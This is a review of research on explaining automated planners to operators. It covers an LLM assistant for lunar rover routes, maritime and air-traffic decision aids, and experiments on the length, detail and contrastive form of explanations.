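*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that combines planner reruns with text from a language model. The simulated rover is based on VIPER, a NASA rover for finding ice and other volatile substances near a lunar pole. In the simulation, the rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Drilling takes 5.5 hours per site, which leaves about 7.5 hours for everything else. The rover's speed varies with its direction, because driving straight towards or away from the low sun interferes with its cameras.

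The planner works in four steps:

1. It picks ten candidate drill sites, scoring each place by a weighted sum of the estimated value of its ice and the uncertainty of the estimate.
2. It compares the possible choices and orderings of three sites, and takes the fastest feasible one.
3. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many journeys with random driving speeds and averages the results, to decide the order of all the stops. NASA's own mission-planning tool uses the same kind of search.
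4. It adds detours for surveying where there is time to spare.

The tree search maximises a reward for completed tasks minus penalties for time. Scientists who review the route want to know other things, such as how likely the rover is to run late. They can ask the assistant such questions in ordinary language. A language model chooses from eight tools, which can change the start time, add a stop, force a different order or simulate the plan repeatedly to estimate the risk of delay. It can also retrieve mission documents, the planner's source code and earlier results. Its instructions require every factual claim to come from a tool or the question.

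A typical exchange might be about the order of the drill sites. The original plan takes 20.15 hours. When Ho and colleagues forced a different order, the planner returned a 24.45-hour route, which exceeds the limit. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) had already proposed comparing plans this way. The language model lets people who don't know how to operate the planner make such comparisons.

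Ho and colleagues wrote 115 questions of the kind a science team might ask and gave each one four times to four versions of the assistant. Some questions required comparisons between plans, estimates of risk or facts from the documents, while others were ambiguous or impossible to answer, such as "is it safe?" The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model. The last column is the share of cases in which the model responded as the question required, whether by answering, asking for clarification or refusing.

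| Version | What the model had besides the question | Supported claims | Right tools and arguments | Right kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Nothing | 26.7% | – | 78.0% |
| Closed-book | Instructions | 56.1% | – | 33.7% |
| No retrieval | Instructions and tools | 72.6% | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| Full assistant | Instructions, tools and documents | 90.9% | 46.8% | 79.1% |

The full assistant's claims were more faithful than the bare model's by 64.2 percentage points. This measure may be misleading, however, because 56.1% of the closed-book version's claims counted as supported even though it had no access to the plan. That version was instructed to take facts from tools it did not have, and it seldom gave the right kind of response, so it probably declined many questions that it should have answered, and refusals contain few claims that could be false.

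The full assistant chose all the right tools and settings in only 46.8% of cases, and did so in all four attempts for 41.9% of the questions. Ho and colleagues point out that it can sometimes reach a correct answer by another route. But a wrong setting can produce a faithful answer to a different question. If a scientist asks about starting 12 hours later and the model delays the start by only two hours, it may report the new duration accurately, and checking its claims against the tool's output would not reveal the mistake. An interface could reduce this risk by displaying the settings of each rerun beside the answer.

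### Answers that change with the wording

Ho and colleagues also reworded questions and found that the answers stayed the same for single facts, reruns with new conditions and estimates of risk. The assistant gave the correct figure whether the question used the plan's "buffer", "slack" or "remaining margin", but it showed its arithmetic for only two of the three terms.

The assistant gave inconsistent explanations when asked questions such as "why does the path do Y?" When Ho and colleagues asked in several ways how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula, but at other times claimed that the planner puts the value of the ice first and uses uncertainty only to break ties. A scientist who believed the second answer would misunderstand why the rover was heading for a poorly mapped site.

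*Explainable Planning* (2017) distinguishes between helping someone make sense of a plan and explaining why the planner chose it. The rover assistant was consistent about the plan's contents, such as its duration, but not about the planner's reasons. The unfaithful answers were about features of the planner's code that the retrieved documents do not explain, such as the zigzag course for driving towards the sun. Better documents would probably help. The instructions may also contribute, because they forbid technical terms such as "reward function", so the model has to find other words for the formula that decides between routes. A safer design would compute the reasons from the planner's records and use the language model only to phrase them.

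### Language models as judges

The test produced 1,840 responses from GPT-5.4 alone, too many for the researchers to label by hand, so they used a second language model as a judge. The judge compared each response with the tool outputs and a reference answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 judged a version of the assistant built on Opus 4.8. Using models from different companies reduces the risk that a judge will favour text like its own.

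To check the judges, Ho and colleagues labelled 50 responses themselves and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They decided to reject any judge below 0.6. Opus 4.8 agreed with 87.8% of the labels, for a kappa of 0.621, which only just passes. With a sample of about 50, one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to roughly 0.56. The judge also disagreed with 12.2% of the labels, a larger share than the 9.1% of claims it marked as unsupported. The score of 90.9% is therefore a rough estimate, but it is far enough above 26.7% that the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

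GPT-5.4 failed as a judge. It agreed with half of the labels, and its kappa was −0.095, slightly worse than chance. Its estimate that 65.3% of the Opus version's claims were faithful is therefore unreliable, and so is the finding that Opus was less faithful than GPT-5.4. Ho and colleagues give one clear example of an Opus error. When asked how much margin the plan had, Opus added that one segment contributed 1.4 hours, a figure that no tool had supplied. This shows that Opus invented details at least once, but not that it did so more often than GPT-5.4.

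Another weakness is that the labels came from the people who built the assistant. Some of these developers work at NASA's Ames Research Center and know the planner well, so they were qualified to recognise a wrong figure. But members of the science team might have disagreed with them about whether an answer was misleading or whether it answered the question.

The paper defines faithfulness as the share of factual claims that the data support, but the abstract reports the 90.9% result as the share of responses that are faithful. If each response made four claims and errors fell at random, about 68% of responses would be free of errors. Errors probably cluster in a few responses, which would bring that share closer to 90.9%. The share of error-free responses matters more to an operator, because one false claim may be enough to change a decision.

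OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since this test, and the same assistant might score higher with one of them. A developer who switches models would need to repeat the test and validate the judge again.

### Explanations from written rules

A developer can avoid invented reasons by generating explanations from explicit rules. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues do this for the COLREGs in *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*. Their system takes the position, course and speed that ships broadcast by radio and turns them into facts such as "the other ship is ahead". Rules written in Prolog, a programming language for logical inference, then classify the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking and recommend whether to give way. The facts that satisfied the rule form the explanation. An officer can read it as a short summary,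 a fuller paragraph or a complete list of facts, and can explore how the recommendation would change in "what if" scenarios.

El-Mihoub and colleagues tested the classification on 101 pairs of ships from a standard set of encounters and report 100% accuracy. The COLREGs don't define how wide the sector "ahead" of a ship is, so the researchers tried angles from 4 to 12 degrees on either side of the bow to find the range that worked best. They then varied the tolerances for borderline positions and movements in the same way. They tuned these settings on the same encounters they used for the final score, so accuracy on new encounters may be lower.

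The score also covers only the classification, and some of the published sentences appear to be wrong. Under Rule 15, a ship must give way when the other ship is crossing on her starboard side. One sample explanation correctly says that own ship must give way, but it places the other ship on own ship's port side, in which case the other ship would have to give way. The list of facts for the same case gives the sides correctly. In the published code for another summary, the sentence names the wrong ship as the one that must give way.

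These errors are in text that people wrote to accompany the rules, so even a system that Rudin would call interpretable can give a false explanation. A fixed sentence repeats its error in every encounter of that type, which is dangerous in use but makes the error easy to find in testing, since a program could convert each sentence back into facts and compare them with the rule.

### Length and delay

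*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measures the length of explanations, and the delay in producing them, for an adviser that tells taxi drivers where to find passengers. One neural network predicts demand in each square of a city grid, and a second recommends a move. The explanation shows one coloured map of demand and supply, arrows for the move the adviser would recommend from every square, and a short list of the inputs that most affected the prediction. The paper compares this method with LIME, a common method that varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. LIME produced five separate maps for each recommendation.

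On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, ADESSE's explanations had a reported size of 840, compared with 2,810 for LIME's, and took 1.3 seconds to generate instead of 10.0. On the largest grid, 80 by 80, ADESSE took 25.5 seconds, although Schleibaum and colleagues describe the delay as a few seconds for all the models. In a second task, fighting wildfires from the air, ADESSE's explanations were about 30% smaller than LIME's.

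Schleibaum and colleagues do not define the unit they use for explanation size. Their figures for ADESSE match a count of two values per square plus 40, on every grid and in both tasks. The measure therefore seems to describe how much data the explanation contains rather than how much a person has to read. A person can take in 840 values at a glance on a well-drawn map, but would need several minutes to read 840 words. For an operator's display, reading time or the number of separate items would be a better measure. Developers can also shorten an explanation by having it answer a contrastive question.

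A word limit is simpler still. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for the interval between an alarm on an autonomous vessel and a remote operator taking over. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, receives a camera view with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on the water. It selects a path or instructs the vessel to hold its position. It also fills in three text fields for the operator: what is in view, what that implies and what to do. Each field is limited to 15 words, so the whole explanation is at most 45 words, which take about 11 seconds to read at 240 words a minute.

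They tested several models on 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. A GPT-5 judge scored each description from 0 to 1 against a short text written by people. The best model scored 0.866 and took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.830 in 5.7 seconds, and the difference in scores is within the margin of error. Including reading time, the slower explanation would take longer than a busy crew member's one-minute response time, while the faster one would take about 17 seconds. OpenAI's models scored highest overall. The judge was not told which company's model had written each description, but it was also an OpenAI model and might have favoured a familiar style.

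### What these tests cannot show

Christensen and colleagues found that some low-scoring descriptions still contained sensible advice. A model that mistook a diver's flag for an ordinary buoy might recommend slowing down and keeping clear. An operator could easily approve this text without learning that there were people under the water. Models that described a scene well also did not always choose a good path. The best model at choosing paths picked one that most human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap.

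The note about the ferry from the first section could pass tests of faithfulness, length and delay. It could also pass a test of completeness if the developer defined completeness by the planner's cost terms. People who know how position reports go wrong should decide whether a display also needs to show a report's age.

Reactions to an explanation are hard to predict from its text. El-Mihoub and colleagues asked 17 students who were new to navigation tools how each type of explanation affected their trust. Most types raised trust or made no difference, but explanations that showed a different recommendation for a similar situation lowered it for some students. The researchers suggest that these students saw the difference as inconsistency, though it may only have shown where a rule stops applying. An experienced officer might find the same information reassuring.

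Schleibaum and colleagues had 28 people play a taxi game with both kinds of explanation. With ADESSE, the players were more satisfied and chose their moves about 27% faster. They also earned more points (98.2 against 90.2), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They may have decided faster because they understood the advice better, or because they had stopped checking it, which would be dangerous. The results don't show which, because the game had no deliberate errors for the players to catch.

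## What practitioners say they need to check a decision

In several studies, ships' officers, air traffic controllers and other practitioners tried out a planner or watched it work, and researchers recorded their comments. Most of these studies are small and few measure performance, so they are most useful for the objections practitioners raised.

### Comparing the proposal with another manoeuvre

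Jose and colleagues showed their contrastive explanations to four mariners with management-level deck officer certificates (master or chief mate). In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, each officer watched videos of four encounters on a ferry route in calm weather and wrote down whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. Two encounters involved one other ship, and two involved a pair of ships.

All four officers accepted the proposals in the single-ship encounters. One paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the track on the map was enough to understand the manoeuvre. Another found comparisons useful in encounters with several ships and thought they could shorten reaction times. The group's ratings, however, suggested that explanations added to the workload. Both could be true if comparisons save time in complicated traffic but waste it in simple traffic.

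The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest displaying them on request. This would remove clutter from simple encounters, but a supervisor who has misread an encounter as simple may see no reason to ask for an explanation when it matters most.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre for the comparison themselves. One proposed that the system offer a first alternative, which the supervisor could replace. The officers also asked for alternatives with different passing distances and different times to the closest point of approach. The program could offer alternatives with reduced speed, but one officer considered these unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. A developer who lists everything a ship can physically do will therefore include comparisons that few officers would make.

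The answers might also differ for a larger ship. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots, so a poor choice can be corrected quickly. One officer said comparisons may be more useful on a heavy ship, which responds slowly and whose crew must commit to a manoeuvre much earlier.

Jose and colleagues suggest that the officers doubted whether they had enough information partly because the display lacked what navigators normally have, such as an electronic chart system, radar plotting and a camera view. Without these, the officers could read the planner's reasons but had nothing independent to check them against. The simulation gave the planner the other ships' exact positions, so the officers had no position errors to find, but a supervisor at sea would have such errors to find.

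### Marking the traffic that matters

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that propose clearances, such as a change of height or heading. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched two of these agents manage a simulated sector and commented aloud. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time. The other, Falcon, is an optimiser that plans complete paths for groups of aircraft together.

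After talking with controllers, the researchers chose to mark the relevant aircraft, meaning those that limit what an agent can safely and efficiently do with the selected aircraft. Hawk, one of the two agents, marks any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon, the other agent, also marks aircraft that affect those aircraft, and so on along the chain. The display lists recent clearances for both agents and draws Falcon's planned paths.

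Controllers could tell from the markings, without reading a written explanation or a cost table, that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups. Hawk had marked an aircraft called TomJet because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, an aircraft ten nautical miles behind would need 25 minutes to close to the five-mile minimum separation.

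Markings did not explain every decision. The controllers could see the surrounding traffic and the instructions, but they could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft, AKK8, when they thought it could have returned to its own navigation. A contrastive explanation would give the reason Hawk chose another heading instead of doing that, but Procter and colleagues did not test one.

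Falcon's complete plans had the opposite problem. Controllers appreciated seeing what the agent planned for every aircraft, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". Falcon optimises aircraft together, so it may turn one aircraft because of another that never comes near it. A display that marked only the nearest traffic would be easier to read but would sometimes omit the reason for a turn. Procter and colleagues conclude that more complex agents need better-matched displays, but they do not yet have one for Falcon.

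The paper describes its findings as preliminary and does not report how many controllers took part. The comments therefore show that a controller can diagnose an agent from its markings, but not how often controllers would succeed. The study also did not compare the display with one that lacked the markings.

### Playing a manoeuvre forward

Operators can judge a planned path more easily when they can watch the traffic move along with it. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system developed by the marine technology company Wärtsilä. AIM suggests changes of course or speed, and its "play ahead" function simulates the result on the electronic chart.

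The participants were 19 Swedish navigators, including seven fourth-year students in a master mariner programme. They worked in a bridge simulator in groups of three, each steering one of three ships in the same traffic. Each group completed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, and then discussed them in an hour-long interview.

The navigators thought playing ahead contributed more to safety than any other feature. Radar shows the present situation, and navigators have to work out in their heads how it will develop. With AIM, they could see the possible consequences of a turn and estimate when to return to the original route. One participant wanted the computer to do these calculations so that he could use his seamanship to evaluate the result.

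AIM assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed. The participants knew that real ships do not always do so, and some suggested that ships share their planned routes. Aylward and colleagues caution that this would help only if ships followed those routes. A simulated future looks just as definite when its assumption is false, so a display should probably state the assumption next to the animation.

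The participants described AIM as a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it generated its suggestions. They also praised the simple interface and recognised that more information could overload them. Before the test, 15 of the 19 had a positive or very positive attitude to decision support and none had a negative one, so more sceptical navigators might have liked AIM less. The scenarios also had calm weather, good visibility and only three ships, and in these conditions AIM's suggestions usually matched the navigators' own plans.

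First impressions had a lasting effect. Participants generally dismissed AIM, and even considered it potentially dangerous, when an early suggestion conflicted with their own plan. They seemed more tolerant of later disagreements if the early suggestions had matched their plans. The Bluebird controllers also grew more negative as they watched an agent repeatedly fail to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

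Skilled operators can reasonably judge a planner partly by whether they agree with it, but this check misses any error they share with the planner. Goodwill from an easy start could also lead them to accept a bad suggestion later. Aylward and colleagues did not test for this, because they recorded opinions and did not score decisions.

### Checking the data behind a route

Ocean route planning gives operators more time to investigate than collision avoidance does. In *Autonomy aweigh*, Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues (2025) asked experienced seafarers to plan routes of two to five days that used as little fuel as possible. Twenty worked in a ship simulator while keeping watch, and 48 others planned routes online. Everyone used three tools: a digital chart, a program that suggested routes, and a version of the same program that let them edit its suggestions. The program compared routes by fuel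 use, travel time, arrival time and weather warnings.

In interviews, 16 of the 20 participants in the simulator group talked about access to the underlying data. Some compared the full wave-height data with a suggested route to work out how the program had planned it. Eleven said the program was limited in how well it helped them master the situation, and a major limitation was unclear data, such as weather information of unknown age. Ten mentioned limits to how well they could understand the algorithm, including doubts about how certain its suggestions were. One suggested improvement was a traffic-light signal for the program's confidence.

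Zoubir and colleagues conclude that seafarers' trust depended more on being able to cross-check the output than on the program's reliability scores. They regard this checking as part of the seafarers' professional role, even though it slows the task. Some participants found it a nuisance. A navigator planning a three-day passage can spend ten minutes comparing wave maps, but a supervisor who must respond within a minute needs the program to select the one or two readings worth checking.

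The seafarers wanted to check decisions, but not to do the calculations themselves. They preferred to have a computer collect and process the weather data and a person decide what to do about it. The two groups together rated how automated each part of route planning should be, from 1 (completely human) to 6 (completely automated). The averages were 3.9 for gathering information and 4.0 for analysing it, but 2.8 for choosing a route and 3.0 for carrying out the choice.

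The editing function let participants move a waypoint and see the new fuel use and travel time when they saved the route. Participants trusted the program without this function no more than the digital chart. With it, average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 3.97 to 5.00 in the simulator and from 4.05 to 4.40 online. Trying out a change may have helped participants understand the suggestion, or they may have liked being in control. Zoubir and colleagues did not measure the fuel efficiency of the final routes, so it is unclear whether editing improved them.

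Faulty inputs also worried the seafarers surveyed in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026). Of 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They looked at still images of two traffic situations, described what they would do, and then saw an assistant's decision with scores for the importance of speed and rudder.

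Respondents found the assistant's output easy to understand but rarely changed their minds after seeing it. They had little reason to, since the assistant was always right and their own answers were mostly correct. In their comments, they warned that failed sensors, GPS jamming or false GPS signals could cause the assistant to make mistakes, and that junior officers might stop thinking for themselves. Importance scores cannot resolve the first concern, because they do not show whether the inputs were correct.

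### Objections from outside the planner's model

The clearest disagreement with a planner came in an encounter with two ships approaching head-on. Three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study declined the planner's manoeuvre so that they could talk to the other ships. The planner cannot call another ship, so no explanation comparing its candidate tracks could have addressed their objection. The fourth officer accepted the manoeuvre and said the comparison had helped.

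The route-planning program had similar gaps. It suggested one route through the Strait of Messina without taking into account that a ship must take on a pilot there. A navigator who knows the strait would notice this quickly, but a less experienced one might not. Twelve of the 20 seafarers whom Zoubir and colleagues interviewed found some suggestions intrusive, for example because the program proposed routes they would never sail. The same number stressed that they remained responsible for the route, and often added that they could ignore the program.

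Aylward and colleagues' participants used "seamanship" for much of what AIM lacked. Their definitions varied, but a common element was considering how one's own actions affect other vessels. AIM calculates solutions for its own ship and does not consider encounters between the others. A turn that solves the problem for AIM's ship could leave two nearby vessels in conflict and force one of them to turn back towards AIM's ship. The navigators all agreed that an algorithm could not have seamanship, although a developer could at least model how a ship's actions affect other vessels.

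Procter and colleagues found that controllers might not trust an agent whose behaviour was understandable and safe if that behaviour fell short of their standards of good controlling. In the case of AKK8, the controllers objected to what one called "over controlling". They disliked the instructions themselves, so a clearer explanation would not have removed the objection. To satisfy them, the developer would have to change the rules or the cost function that produced the instructions.

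Professional standards can also be mistaken or out of date, and an optimiser may find a sound plan that no controller would have chosen. Researchers cannot tell from the Bluebird sessions whether a plan was unprofessional or just unfamiliar, because the controllers' judgement was the only standard. They would need to compare outcomes, such as delay, fuel use and the number of instructions, and then ask controllers whether the plan would cause problems that those figures don't measure.

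Interviews may also miss information that practitioners use without thinking about it. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) spent several shifts observing an emergency control centre in Wales for *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*. A clinician and an allocator there monitor nearly 2,000 calls a day and send specialist teams to about 15 incidents. Most of the communication the researchers recorded was between these two, and much of it was updates that neither had asked for. If a developer asked only which data staff look at, staff might not mention what they learn from a colleague across the desk.

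### Stated needs and measured performance

Practitioners can report what they found missing, but their preferences may not predict which display would improve their decisions. The participants had little time to form settled opinions. Jose and colleagues' sessions lasted up to 45 minutes, Aylward and colleagues' about four hours, and Zoubir and colleagues' participants had at most 20 minutes with each tool. An explanation that seems interesting on the first day may annoy operators or go unread by the hundredth encounter.

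Small samples make it hard to estimate how common a preference is. Three of the four officers wanted to choose their own alternative. If the four had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all officers who want this would run from 19% to 99%. A small group can also miss a need. If one officer in five has a need, the chance that nobody in a random group of four has it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In a group of 20, it falls to about 1%. A handful of interviews can therefore justify adding an item to a display, but not leaving one out.

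How researchers ask questions also affects the counts. Zoubir and colleagues introduced four aspects of autonomy in turn and asked which features of the program supported each. Sixteen participants talked about data access during this discussion, but only four raised data and transparency concerns in the general feedback at the end. Some probably felt they had already covered the subject, so the two figures are best read as rough upper and lower estimates of how many considered it important.

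Measured effects can differ from reported ones. The officers' ratings suggested that explanations increased workload, but the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, not mental workload. The studies used different displays and tasks, so neither result refutes the other. Even a small study can collect both kinds of evidence. In *FleetScape* (2026), researchers tested six expert drone pilots on a display for supervising a fleet. They measured the pilots' situation awareness with SAGAT, using questions such as which buildings had a drone working on them, and also asked the pilots to rate their own awareness. Collecting both lets researchers check whether the pilots who feel best informed actually are.

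There is less evidence from railways. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) reports interviews with current and former railway staff. The researchers conducted them because they knew of no systematic study of train drivers' views on the new technologies. Thorslund, Babel and Rosberg (2025) found that simplicity, clarity and functional relevance were priorities for remote train operators' workstations, and that passenger and freight drivers had different needs. These priorities concern the whole workstation and do not specify what an explanation should contain, but the drivers' differing needs suggest that one display may not suit everyone even within a profession.

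### The content practitioners ask for

The studies of ships and aircraft support a fairly consistent list of what an explanation should contain, although no study tested the whole list. The list agrees in part with the findings of van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023). *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* used a cognitive task analysis, a method for breaking expert work down into its decisions and the information each one needs. It identified four kinds of content: what the system perceives, its reasoning, its decisions and its planned actions.

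| Content | Evidence from practitioners | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant objects | Controllers diagnosed an agent from the aircraft it marked; officers may have missed their radar and chart data | Several studies: Procter and colleagues, Jose and colleagues, van de Merwe and colleagues |
| Intended path | Navigators valued playing a manoeuvre ahead; one officer needed only the track in a simple encounter | Several studies: Aylward and colleagues, Jose and colleagues, Procter and colleagues |
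| Deciding limit | Navigators and seafarers wanted to know why a suggestion appeared, but did not ask specifically for the limit that decided it | Indirect: Aylward and colleagues, Zoubir and colleagues |
| Margin | Officers wanted alternatives with other passing distances and times; controllers judged a risk by its closing speed | Two studies: Jose and colleagues, Procter and colleagues |
| Credible alternative | Officers wanted to choose the comparison; seafarers compared and edited routes | Two studies: Jose and colleagues, Zoubir and colleagues |
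| Uncertainty, including the age of data | Seafarers questioned old weather data and faulty sensors; navigators wanted to know other ships' intentions | Several studies: Zoubir and colleagues, Jirak and colleagues, Aylward and colleagues |
| Factors the planner omits | Practitioners raised radio calls, compulsory pilots and effects on other ships | Inferred from objections in three studies: Jose and colleagues, Zoubir and colleagues, Aylward and colleagues |

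The deciding limit has the weakest support from practitioners, but how planners work gives a good argument for including it. An explanation drawn only from costs can leave out the limit that decided the choice, as with route C and its wave limit. Operators who do not know about the limit cannot ask for it, so practitioners' requests are a poor guide to whether it should be included.

A planner leaves out countless factors, so a list of them all would be useless. A developer could instead record practitioners' objections during trials and display an omission only where it matters, such as a note about pilots when a route enters a strait where they are compulsory.

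Most of the list can fit into a short message. Here is an invented example for the turn that avoids the ferry, assuming a minimum distance of 800 metres: "Turn to starboard for ferry. Passes at 900 metres, minimum 800. Holding course: 200. Ferry's position three minutes old; assumes steady course." It is 22 words long and takes about six seconds to read. The chart can show the ferry and the planned track. Unlike the original note, this message gives the supervisor a reason to check the ferry's current position.

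## Experiments on length, detail and presentation

A developer could expand the 22-word message about the ferry with its speed, the depth of the water or a second alternative, but each addition would take time to read. Several experiments have measured how longer or more detailed explanations affect people's speed, accuracy and opinions. Most participants were members of the public who had no professional knowledge of the task and usually faced no strict time limit.

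### Which additions take the most time

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, had people check a fictitious system's recommendations for imaginary aliens. The system recommended meals in one version of the experiment and medicines in the other. Participants saw a few observations about an alien, the system's rules and its recommendation, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. They had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the explanation, which was 2, 6 or 10 lines long. The researchers also varied the number of new concepts and how often the same terms appeared.

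*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same team, reports a similar experiment with 2, 5 and 10 lines. Participants had two more tasks, which were to predict a recommendation from the rules and to work out whether changing one observation would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good.

A new concept is a term that the explanation itself defines. For example, one rule might define "windy" as an alien coughing or checking the news, and a later rule would use "windy". The alternative is to embed the definition by writing "coughing or checking the news" in the later rule. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly, with the range across the meal and medicine versions.

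| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Embedding concepts instead of defining them separately | −15 to −12 | −13 to −8 |
| One more repetition of the same terms | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |

Ten lines therefore took about 8 or 9 seconds longer than two in the later experiment, and 26 to 30 seconds longer in the earlier one, which is about half of a busy crew member's one-minute response time. In both experiments, each new concept added more time than each extra line. Participants were faster with one long line than with two short ones they had to connect, although the researchers had expected separate definitions to save time.

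A route planner's display could easily introduce such a concept by defining "Zone 2" as water less than 15 metres deep or within 500 metres of the shore, and then reporting that the route avoids Zone 2. The experiments suggest that the display should describe the water directly. The risk index that Gezer and colleagues use is also a new concept for navigators, although they already know the closest point of approach.

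Questions about a changed observation took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and participants got more of them wrong. Explanations based on the smallest change that would make another route the best one should therefore give the result, such as "Route C would be chosen if waves dropped to 4.0 metres", rather than leave the operator to work it out from the rules.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

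Narayanan and colleagues conclude that their changes had little effect on accuracy, but by their own figures, accuracy in the medicine version fell significantly as the explanation got longer. The paper presents the coefficient as a logistic regression result, but it is too precise for that with 73 participants, so it is probably the change in the proportion of correct answers. If so, participants were right about 14 percentage points less often with ten lines than with two. New concepts raised accuracy in the medicine version, perhaps because they made people think more slowly and carefully. Lage and colleagues found that none of their changes to the explanations, including length and new concepts, significantly altered accuracy.

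The design of both experiments could hide errors. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded people who failed the practice questions. In the later experiment, these and a few other exclusions removed more than half of the 900 recruits. Those who remained could stay accurate by taking longer. Accuracy was much lower in pilot tests with time pressure, which operators with a response deadline also face, and Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit would turn slower answers into wrong ones.

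Narayanan and colleagues found that participants liked longer explanations less, rating ten-line explanations about 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than two-line ones on a ten-point scale. However, the participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish faster, so their ratings may partly reflect their pay.

The task also covers only part of an operator's job. Participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules and observations, but they couldn't check whether the rules and observations themselves were right.

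### Shortening an answer with a foil

A contrastive explanation can be shorter because it leaves out reasons that apply equally to the proposal and the foil. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter these explanations are for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose actions based on their goals and their information about the world. Such an agent's options form a tree in which each goal either requires all of its sub-goals or offers a choice between them.

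In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

- The agent's goal is to get kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann, who has coffee in her office, is out.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

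If the user asks why it did not borrow a colleague's card, only the second and fifth parts remain. The program drops the reasons for getting kitchen coffee, since these would apply to either card. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those first. When the user names no foil, the answer is longer because the program keeps every reason relevant to at least one possible foil.

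Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared full answers with contrastive ones. Once the full answers had more than ten parts, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length however long the full answer became. Contrastive answers therefore save the most reading for complicated plans, where a full answer would be hardest to read.

### Trust in contrastive, full and missing explanations

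Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online, and analysed 104 of 161 responses after removing those with failed attention checks or inconsistent answers. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and the third saw none.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. (The two figures for full explanations are swapped elsewhere in the paper.) With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the higher trust was justified, but the experiment did not test whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a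 faulty system.

In the first two scenarios, the contrastive group was also more confident than the full group that the system had acted correctly. In the third and fourth, the full group was less confident than people who had read no explanations. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence, and cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

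Some of these differences may be due to chance or to the materials. The study made many comparisons, and a few of the significant results only just reached the usual threshold. In the last two drone scenarios, the full explanations mention a task to guide a responder, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. This apparent mistake does not appear in the contrastive explanations, so it could account for part of the difference in trust in the drone.

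### What happens when the foil is wrong

At the end of the survey, all the participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the third and fourth, and had no clear preference in the last two.

A poorly chosen foil probably explains the third result. The robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the program compared this with tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." Winikoff points out that participants may not have considered tossing it. If they wondered why the robot turned the pancake at that moment, the useful reason was that the first side was ready, which the program had filtered out.

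The fourth scenario seems to have the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, but its battery was low, so it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone was flying towards the station instead of charging because it had not yet arrived. Most people would probably have asked why it was not guiding the responder, and the explanation omits the reason, which is the low battery.

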